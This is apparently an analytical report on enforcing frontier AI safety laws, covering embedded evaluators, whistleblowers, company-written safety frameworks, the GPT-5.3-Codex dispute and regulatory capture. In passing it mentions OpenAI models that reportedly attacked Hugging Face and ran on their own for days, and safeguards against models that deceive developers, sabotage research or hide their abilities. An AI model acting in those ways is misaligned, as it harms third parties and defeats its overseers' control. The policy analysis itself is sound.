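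NRC inspectors work for the government, and their access doesn't depend on a contract with the plant. They report directly to an agency that can order a reactor to shut down. Embedded AI evaluators can publish a warning or take it to the board, but they can't make the company act on it. NRC inspectors also have licence conditions and detailed technical specifications to check against, whereas AI evaluators often have to work out what counts as an adequate safeguard.

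Inspectors stationed at a site can still miss a hazard. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, acid ate a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel over several years while NRC inspectors were based there. Workers found it in 2002. The NRC's example supports giving inspectors permanent access and legal authority, but they also need the time and expertise to follow up warning signs.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

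Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September 2026 to hosting evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised evaluators employee-like access. The two companies have since set up different arrangements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators in a lower tier, including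 the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR and three AI research organizations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings.

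ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessment teams and chooses which employees they can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of employee-level access.

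OpenAI has some reason to be careful, because a visitor who can read training code may learn secrets valuable to a competitor, and an unconfirmed remark by one employee may be wrong. But if the company selects the witnesses and decides which statements count, an assessor will struggle to find a problem that management wants to hide. Anthropic's terms protect better against this, although Anthropic could also end its voluntary arrangement.

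Neither programme gives regulators a special role. They can read the published reports, and a state Attorney General could compare these reports with the developer's public claims to look for misleading statements. The Attorney General would not learn from the reports about any finding that the developer removed before publication.

### Deciding where to look

More inspections don't necessarily produce much more compliance. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and spread the extra visits at random. The other plants received only the usual inspections, which officials directed where they saw fit.

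Inspectors cited plants in the first group for violations more than twice as often as the others. But those plants complied only slightly more, and their average emissions did not fall significantly.

Inspectors on the extra visits found many ordinary violations but no additional extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted at least five times the limit. The regulator generally reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, so it imposed no more of those penalties. The experiment therefore raised the chance of detection but did little to raise q in the deterrence condition, because q also includes the chance of a sanction.

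Officials were already good at choosing targets. Duflo and colleagues estimated that half the plants would normally receive less than one visit a year, while the plants officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In the study's model, an inspection assigned by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

This is consistent with the California workplace study, in which injuries fell after random inspections. That study sampled only high-injury industries, whereas Gujarat added random visits to a system that already focused on the worst plants.

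There are only a few frontier developers, so an AI regulator has less need to choose between companies, but it must still decide which training run, safeguard or team to examine. An assessor loses the advantage that discretion gave Gujarat's officials if they must follow a fixed checklist or if the developer selects what they examine. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the training run that the two agreed on. Discretion also lets an inspector go easy on a favoured company. Some unannounced checks would still be useful, since a company that knows the schedule can tidy up its records beforehand.

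### Employees who report

Employees can alert an inspector to a problem the company has hidden. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, the news media 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7%. The sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, and hiding a safety fault differs from falsifying accounts. The findings still suggest that a regulator shouldn't rely on its own inspectors alone.

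Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim part of what the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had left under pressure or had lost responsibilities after speaking up.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Even if it gave them 30% of a fine, they would receive at most $300,000 per violation, which may not persuade a well-paid researcher to risk a career. An employer that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000, although LawAI notes that the employee can also sue for damages.

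The bill originally protected contractors too, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis. Lawmakers weakened the bill on 29 August 2025 and again by 5 September, with dozens of deletions and additions. The San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, about the changes that month, and he could not recall many of the details. His communications director attributed them to discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and experts.

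*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies for protection. The criticism is fair for warnings about dangers that break no law. The law protects those warnings only if they come from employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk" as the law defines it. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall below the threshold.

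"Illusion" is too strong a word for the rest of the law, however. SB 53 protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of it, such as a false safety claim or an unreported incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update their boards every quarter on the reports it receives.

Leaving out contractors is more damaging, because developers often hire them to attack models and test safeguards. SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, even if they help a government investigation. Protection would have to come from their contracts instead, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

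Fear can also stop staff from talking to assessors. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them linked their dismissal to how they had communicated with outside evaluators, a link OpenAI disputed. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, employees who believe they were linked to those communications will probably tell assessors less.

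### Who reads the evidence

A regulator needs staff who can understand the information these channels produce. The European Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but only some of them can work on supervising the largest models because the office also handles research, innovation policy and other parts of the AI Act. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

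In New York, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit will lead enforcement of the act and provide technical expertise for other investigations. The Attorney General's office has also encouraged employees of AI companies to come forward. But the unit also covers privacy, scams, cybersecurity and chatbot safety, which are likely to produce far more complaints than frontier models.

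California needs similar expertise in both the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General's office, according to LawAI. The emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, so an alarming report will achieve little unless the two cooperate closely.

Even specialists can have more evidence than they can read. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so many records that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. A regulator with wider access but no additional experts would face the same problem, and would have to trust either AI agents or the developer's account of what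 the records contain.

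## Rules whose content the company writes itself

An inspector who finds a weak safeguard still needs a rule that it breaks. In California, much of that rule is in a document the developer wrote. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes the general approach, in which the law requires a company to plan how it will meet a public goal, such as safe food, but lets the company decide what the plan says. Usually the company must also follow the plan, but Massachusetts required factories only to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals, not to carry them out.

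Fixed technical standards and performance standards leave a company less choice than management-based rules do. A fixed technical standard prescribes equipment or procedures, for example that a developer must keep a model's weights on machines with no internet connection. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the method open, for example that no more than one in a million attempts to get weapon instructions from a model may succeed. A management-based rule requires the developer to decide how to protect the weights and what failure rate to accept, write down these decisions and follow them. Under self-regulation a company may do the same, but no authority can penalize it for stopping.

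American meat plants have worked under a management-based rule since the 1990s. Each plant identifies the hazards at every stage of processing, chooses the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each point and decides how often to check. If a reading exceeds the limit, the plant must find the cause and keep the affected meat off the market. Inspectors don't approve the plan in advance, but they can read the records and take samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules. By contrast, a developer does not violate SB 53 just because its model causes a disaster.

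Coglianese and Lazer recommend rules that companies write themselves where companies differ or their technology changes quickly, and where regulators can't easily measure the results. Frontier AI meets both conditions, since training methods change within months and nobody can directly measure the risk of a rare catastrophe.

### Why let the company write the plan

The main argument for letting a company write its own rules is that it knows most about its risks and how to control them. But as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, this knowledge doesn't give the company a reason to spend money on the public's safety. In the running example, an early release earned the company $20 million, and an accident would do $5 billion in harm, of which the company would bear $500 million. The company would accept an added accident risk of up to 4% if it counted only its own losses, but only 0.4% if it counted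 everyone's. Even if it understood the danger perfectly, a limit it wrote to suit itself would be ten times too high.

A company can also revise a plan faster than a legislature can amend a law. SB 53 requires developers to review their plans every year and lets them make changes at any time, provided they publish any material change and its justification within 30 days, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. But this also lets a company relax a threshold just before a model reaches it, without any official having to accept its reason.

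Published plans let outsiders compare companies, and a good practice at one company suggests that others could adopt it. This works only if the promises are precise enough to check. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such policies. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit. Outsiders could question the coding model's release because xAI had published a numerical limit, so companies that want to avoid such questions have a reason to make vaguer promises.

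### What planning did for pollution

Planning requirements can change what companies do. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 American states that adopted such requirements for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear compared plants that had to plan with plants that did not, using several years of data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Those that had to plan reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process so that it needed less of a chemical.

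The states chose whether to adopt these laws, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes, and found strong evidence that these programmes affect pollution. But it cautions that better monitoring can raise or lower the releases plants report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures.

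Coglianese and Lazer suggest why planning might help even if nobody enforces the plan. Companies often don't look for improvements because they expect the search to cost more than it saves. A factory that has to look may find that it can use less of a chemical and save money. An AI developer might discover a monitoring gap that is cheap to close. But planning alone is less likely to make the developer postpone a profitable release, because the delay would still cost more than it expects to gain.

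### How a framework becomes a legal duty

According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework legally binding, and only the Attorney General can sue under the act over a breach.

The statute is much less demanding about what the framework says on each required topic. For example, a developer must explain what thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law does not set a threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be as it implements the law.

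The EU puts more limits on the content. A provider of a model with systemic risk can sign the Code of Practice to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. Officials can therefore object to what a framework leaves out before the company has broken any promise in it. A provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

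### What developers have promised

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, at the research organization SaferAI, published an assessment of twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 54% overall.

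These scores measure documents, so a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The criteria come from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also worked on the scoring, and another group might have weighted them differently. Low marks are unsurprising in such a young field, but companies could promise much more without inventing anything, since at least one competitor had already made each of the commitments behind the 54%. The gap was widest in governance (who makes safety decisions and who checks them), where the median was 20% and the best commitments together would earn 75%. In risk analysis, the figures were 17% and 39%, perhaps because the methods are still developing.

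Some of the gaps would make a framework hard to enforce. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Most also kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so they could decide not to pause without breaking their commitments.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

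A dispute over what a framework meant began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, the lower of two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level but couldn't rule it out.

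The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore possibly the law. It read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment on the basis of High cybersecurity capability alone. Such safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did monitor the model's internal use, but only after that use had taken place, and it concedes in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on such safeguards.

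OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. In the system card, OpenAI calls the existing wording "ambiguous" and promises to clarify the intended meaning. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a spokesperson expressed confidence that the company had complied with SB 53. The spokesperson said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts had confirmed that conclusion.

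OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can hack but can't sustain a long plan is less likely to succeed in escaping or sabotaging research. But the evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy was thin. In the system card, OpenAI admits that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy, and it takes the model's hacking results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project also pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI applied safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but not when it was unsure about its autonomy.

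Critics also disputed that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who both write about AI safety, came to the same conclusion.

If OpenAI can settle the question itself, SB 53 binds the company only to what it later says it meant. Courts often read a contract term that remains ambiguous against the party that wrote it, because that party could have made it clear. Applied to SB 53, this rule would favour the Midas Project's reading, but it would also encourage developers to promise less, since a court might hold them to the broadest meaning of every sentence.

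A better solution would be to treat any clarification that narrows a duty as a change to the framework. The company would have to publish it with a justification, and it would apply only from then on. OpenAI's note could then cover later use of GPT-5.3-Codex but not any internal use before 5 February. Developers could still correct clumsy wording, but they would have to publish the correction before relying on it.

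California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has not publicly resolved the dispute. His office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The issue came up again in July, when the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). Johnston thought those models had also reached "Critical", the framework's higher danger level, but he conceded that the wording was open to argument because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones in this attack might not have been severe enough.

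Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack, then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into its cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit centres on the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

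Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum. But the older laws allow more than fines, and he also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

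### Weakening a promise once it binds

A developer can avoid future disputes by promising less. Before SB 53, a strict promise could attract staff and customers, and breaking it mainly caused embarrassment. Once the promise is binding, breaking it can also lead to a lawsuit, while a competitor that promised less can act the same way without that legal risk. A large developer probably worries less about the fine than about having to disclose documents in court or being publicly found at fault.

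Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. She says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that the more detailed commitments stayed in Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. She writes for a group that campaigns against such changes, and a company may have good reasons to keep a legal document separate from a policy it revises often. SB 53 also limits what Anthropic can say about the voluntary policy, because it prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

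In February 2026 Anthropic revised the voluntary policy as well, dropping its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

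Neither explanation mentions legal liability, so the revision is weak evidence that SB 53 made Anthropic retreat. The separate compliance document is stronger evidence. Karnofsky's explanation also points to a problem that would remain even if the promise were binding. A company that runs its own tests, and must stop when a model reaches a threshold, has a reason to find that the model is below it. A legal penalty for continuing would strengthen that incentive unless someone else ran or checked the tests.

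Kaplan's argument is reasonable for a company acting alone, since a less careful competitor might build the same dangerous model soon afterwards. It is much weaker against a minimum standard that binds every developer, but SB 53 doesn't set one. OpenAI itself has asked California to write at least one specific safeguard into the law, monitoring models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

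Legislators wouldn't have to write every detail of such a standard. Gallagher notes that in the United States, a nonprofit board writes the accounting rules for companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. A similar board for AI could revise its standards faster than a legislature could, but it would need experts in frontier models, many of whom work for the companies its rules would cover.

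## Regulatory capture

A standards board staffed by people from AI companies might write rules that suit those companies. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler reasoned that a few companies can each gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they pay for lobbying, while the millions of people who bear the cost each lose too little to fight it. He was thinking mostly of rules that raise prices or keep competitors out.

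*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the research, defines capture narrowly as regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies that are supposed to control them, and broadly as special interests of any kind influencing any sort of government intervention. Under the broad definition, almost all successful lobbying is a form of capture.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme accounts. Capture varies in degree, and governments can reduce it.

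A rule change is regulatory capture only if it hurt the public and the industry brought it about. Suppose a state drops a duty to report certain AI incidents. If developers argued openly and correctly that the reports would expose security weaknesses, their lobbying improved the law. If officials took sound advice from a company's engineers because nobody else understood the system, they made good use of expertise. If legislators misread the bill and deleted the duty by mistake, the result is bad policy but not capture.

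Reiss (2014) objects to the word "capture" because it implies that a close relationship between regulator and industry is bad before anyone has asked whether it helps. A regulator that avoided AI developers would learn less about their models. But closeness can also do harm, and the stricter test at least requires anyone alleging capture to look for that harm.

### Reward, information and shared outlook

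A company can capture officials by offering them rewards, such as well-paid jobs later, and politicians by offering them donations. Rules on gifts, donations and later employment address this kind of capture.

Companies can use information to capture an agency without rewarding its officials. In a 2010 article, the law professor Wendy Wagner described how companies can gain control of a decision by sending an agency more technical material than it can process. Officials have to respond to it, and groups with smaller budgets drop out because they can't afford to read it all. A company can also gain control by withholding information that only it has.

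Officials may also come to see the world as the industry does. James Kwak, a law professor who studied financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, called this cultural capture. He argued that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, regard as having higher status, or know socially. Such an official sincerely believes that the industry's preferred policy is right, so a ban on gifts won't change that belief, though colleagues from different backgrounds might.

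### Why an official may stay silent

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out when a reward can persuade an official to stay silent in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). Their model has a legislature, an agency and a regulated company that does work for the public. Only the company always knows its costs, but the agency sometimes finds proof of them. The agency can hide this proof from the legislature but can't invent any.

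Suppose the company's costs are either $10 million or $8 million. The legislature can't tell which, so it pays $10 million, enough to keep a high-cost company in business. A company with low costs keeps the extra $2 million. If the agency reports proof of low costs, the legislature cuts the payment to $8 million. A low-cost company will therefore pay up to $2 million to keep the proof hidden.

Some of the money a company spends to influence an official is wasted, because a bribe has to be disguised and a job created as a reward may cost the company more than it is worth to the official. If each dollar spent is worth 50 cents to the official, a company willing to spend $2 million can make an offer worth at most $1 million. The official will hide the proof unless an honest report brings at least that much in pay, promotion or reputation. The legislature still gains by paying $1 million, because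 the report saves it $2 million. But if the company could reward the official with no waste, the legislature would have to pay the full $2 million and would save nothing by employing the agency.

The legislature can also reduce the company's stake. If it pays a fixed $5 million plus half of the company's actual costs, a high-cost company still receives $10 million, but a low-cost one receives $9 million and keeps only $1 million. The official now needs to gain only $500,000 from an honest report. However, the company has less reason to save money, since it keeps only half of every dollar it saves. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of capture justifies weakening incentives in this way.

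In AI safety the stakes can be much larger. In the running example, releasing a model a month early was worth $20 million to the developer. If an official found a fault that would delay the release by a month, the company could spend up to $20 million on a reward for hiding it. If half the value of that reward reached the official, it would be worth $10 million to them. No agency pays its staff that much for a report. A government would have to rely on other measures, such as punishing concealment, barring officials from jobs with companies they supervised, or making sure several people see the same evidence. Many officials would also refuse any offer, but a model of purely self-interested officials doesn't account for this.

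The paper also shows that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, because the only favour the agency can offer is to withhold what it knows. That favour is useful to a developer that wants to hide a fault, but not to a safety group that wants the fault known.

Regulatory capture can occur without a bargain between the developer and the official. An official who accepts a developer's test results instead of repeating the tests saves weeks of work, and the developer avoids an unwelcome finding. Both gain without discussing it, so the official has no evidence of a deal to hide.

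### Does the revolving door make officials lenient?

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator, or those who advise it, and the companies it regulates. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) compares the promise of a future job with a bribe as ways to reward leniency. A job is usually legal, and it lets the next official see how the company treated the last one.

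Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found evidence of such leniency in a 2018 study of American patent examiners. Examiners granted significantly more patents to companies that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other companies that might have hired them. The patent office issued lower-quality patents as a result, judging by how often later patents cited them.

A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and co-authors found roughly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. It followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading financial accounts. Those who later left for private law firms had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively than those who didn't. A government lawyer who wants a better-paid job may do best by showing their skill in court.

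The findings are compatible, because the two groups of employers wanted different things. A company applying for a patent gains directly from a lenient examiner. A law firm wants someone who can win cases, and it can see in court records who does. AI developers could want either, since they need people who are good at finding faults in models but would also profit from an official who overlooked faults in their own. Publishing the reasons for officials' decisions would make it easier for them to build a reputation on skill.

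A permanent ban on officials joining the industry would probably do more harm than good. New AI regulators need people with recent experience of frontier models, and few of them would accept a government salary if they could never go back. A waiting period, along with a rule that officials step aside from cases involving any company they are negotiating a job with, would deter fewer recruits.

### Fukushima

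Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011 is among the best-documented cases of a captured safety agency. In March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012, an independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament reported that the disaster was man-made. The commission described the relationship between the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO, as a typical example of regulatory capture.

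The commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the site's ground level could cut off all power to the plant, but the regulators did not make TEPCO fix the problem. Years earlier, another government safety body had considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power. It told the operators that they didn't need to, then asked them to write the justification for that decision.

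This evidence meets the stricter test fairly well. The public needed plants that could survive a long power cut, the guidelines didn't require this, and the industry had pressed regulators to avoid costly new requirements. Another cause was that the main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its officials would have faced some pressure to keep reactors running even if TEPCO had never contacted them. Japan replaced the regulator in September 2012 with an authority outside that ministry.

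The European AI Office has a similar but milder conflict, because it both promotes AI innovation in Europe and supervises the largest models. A separate supervisor would avoid the conflict, but it would have to compete with the rest of the Commission for the few people who understand these models.

### What AI policy experts worry about

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They asked how companies were influencing American AI policy. The experts most often mentioned these channels:

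| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, directly or through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Company money and computing power influence what researchers study | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release only favourable examples | 9 |
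| Status | Officials defer to people with technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence what journalists report | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, whereas Stigler described companies using strict rules against competitors. That strategy came up in only three interviews, and one expert thought it didn't apply to an industry whose training runs cost billions of dollars.

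The later state laws support the experts on this point, because their revenue threshold leaves a new competitor with fewer obligations than the incumbents.

One former congressional staff member said companies like to argue over technical details because they have better data than anyone else. Several experts also described AI companies hiring former government staff as lobbyists, although they disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered at the time. Some expected it to matter more once regulators had rules to interpret. The interviews took place before any of the four laws' duties for frontier models applied, so they provide little evidence about enforcement. They also record only what a small group of experts believed, and don't measure how much any channel of influence changed a decision.

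In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They call capture an emergency, but say the study doesn't measure how far it occurs. Their list includes breaking existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways, but a company that ignores a copyright law hasn't captured the regulator unless it also influenced how the regulator responded.

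### What companies tell agencies in public

When an American federal agency proposes a rule, anyone can submit comments, and the agency must consider them. If AI companies were using Wagner's method, their comments should contain more technical material than other commenters'. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

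In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Commenters of every kind cited their own work, but 38 accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups.

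Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. That is reasonable, but the study only partly tests Wagner's theory. It compares comments of equal length, which leaves out the effect of volume, a large part of how Wagner thinks companies overwhelm agencies. A comment can also be highly technical without citing anything.

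Companies may also divide the work with trade associations, which often represent the same businesses and cited legal sources about three times as often as the businesses did. Companies can also save their most persuasive material for private meetings. Tran and colleagues note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, and that they could not measure the comments' effect.

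### The changes to SB 53

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the technology industry lobbied before SB 53 was weakened by amendments, such as those that lowered the maximum penalty and removed whistleblower protection for contractors.

Many companies favored the direction of the changes, and companies took part in the negotiations. To establish capture, a critic would also need to show that lobbying caused each change and that the change hurt the public.

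The changes differ in how much harm they do. There is a public-interest case for keeping summaries of internal risk confidential, since publishing a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. It is much less clear how the public benefited when contractors who test models for dangerous abilities lost their protection against retaliation.

It is less clear why the bill was softened. According to Senator Wiener's office, companies were only one of several groups in the discussions. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also gave Wiener reason to soften this bill, even without new pressure from companies. The companies also disagreed, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

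Lobbying doesn't always get a company everything it asks for. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law makes a much smaller concession by letting developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard, which spares them duplicate paperwork without obviously reducing safety.

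Of all the amendments, the removal of contractors from the rules looks most like regulatory capture, but no published evidence shows which company, if any, asked for it. A public record of who proposed each amendment, and why, would settle much of the question.

### When advisers change employers

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on how California should implement SB 53 shows how small the pool of experts is. In notes to their list of contributors, Ziosi and colleagues write that three contributors changed jobs after finishing their work on the report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, another writer, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports.

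These moves show that developers and the state recruit from the same small group. People who worked on the report together may now represent a company and its regulator, which could help them exchange information faster but also encourage the shared outlook that Kwak described.

The moves don't show that anyone softened the report to please a future employer. To test that, an investigator would need to know when each person began discussing the new job and how the drafts changed afterwards. The evidence on patent examiners doesn't apply directly, because contributors to a report can't grant a company anything. The published text calls for more independent testing and fuller reporting of serious incidents, neither of which obviously benefits developers. Chen's move to the state may even make capture less likely, by giving the office an expert who can question a company's claims.

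### Fear of capture as an argument against regulators

Ball (2025), writing before he joined OpenAI, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the danger of capture is a reason not to put a single government regulator in charge. He says that officials in complex technical fields will tend to defer to the companies they supervise, even if nobody is corrupt. He worries even more about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who all stand to lose business to AI, because a central regulator would give them one place to lobby for rules that hold it back.

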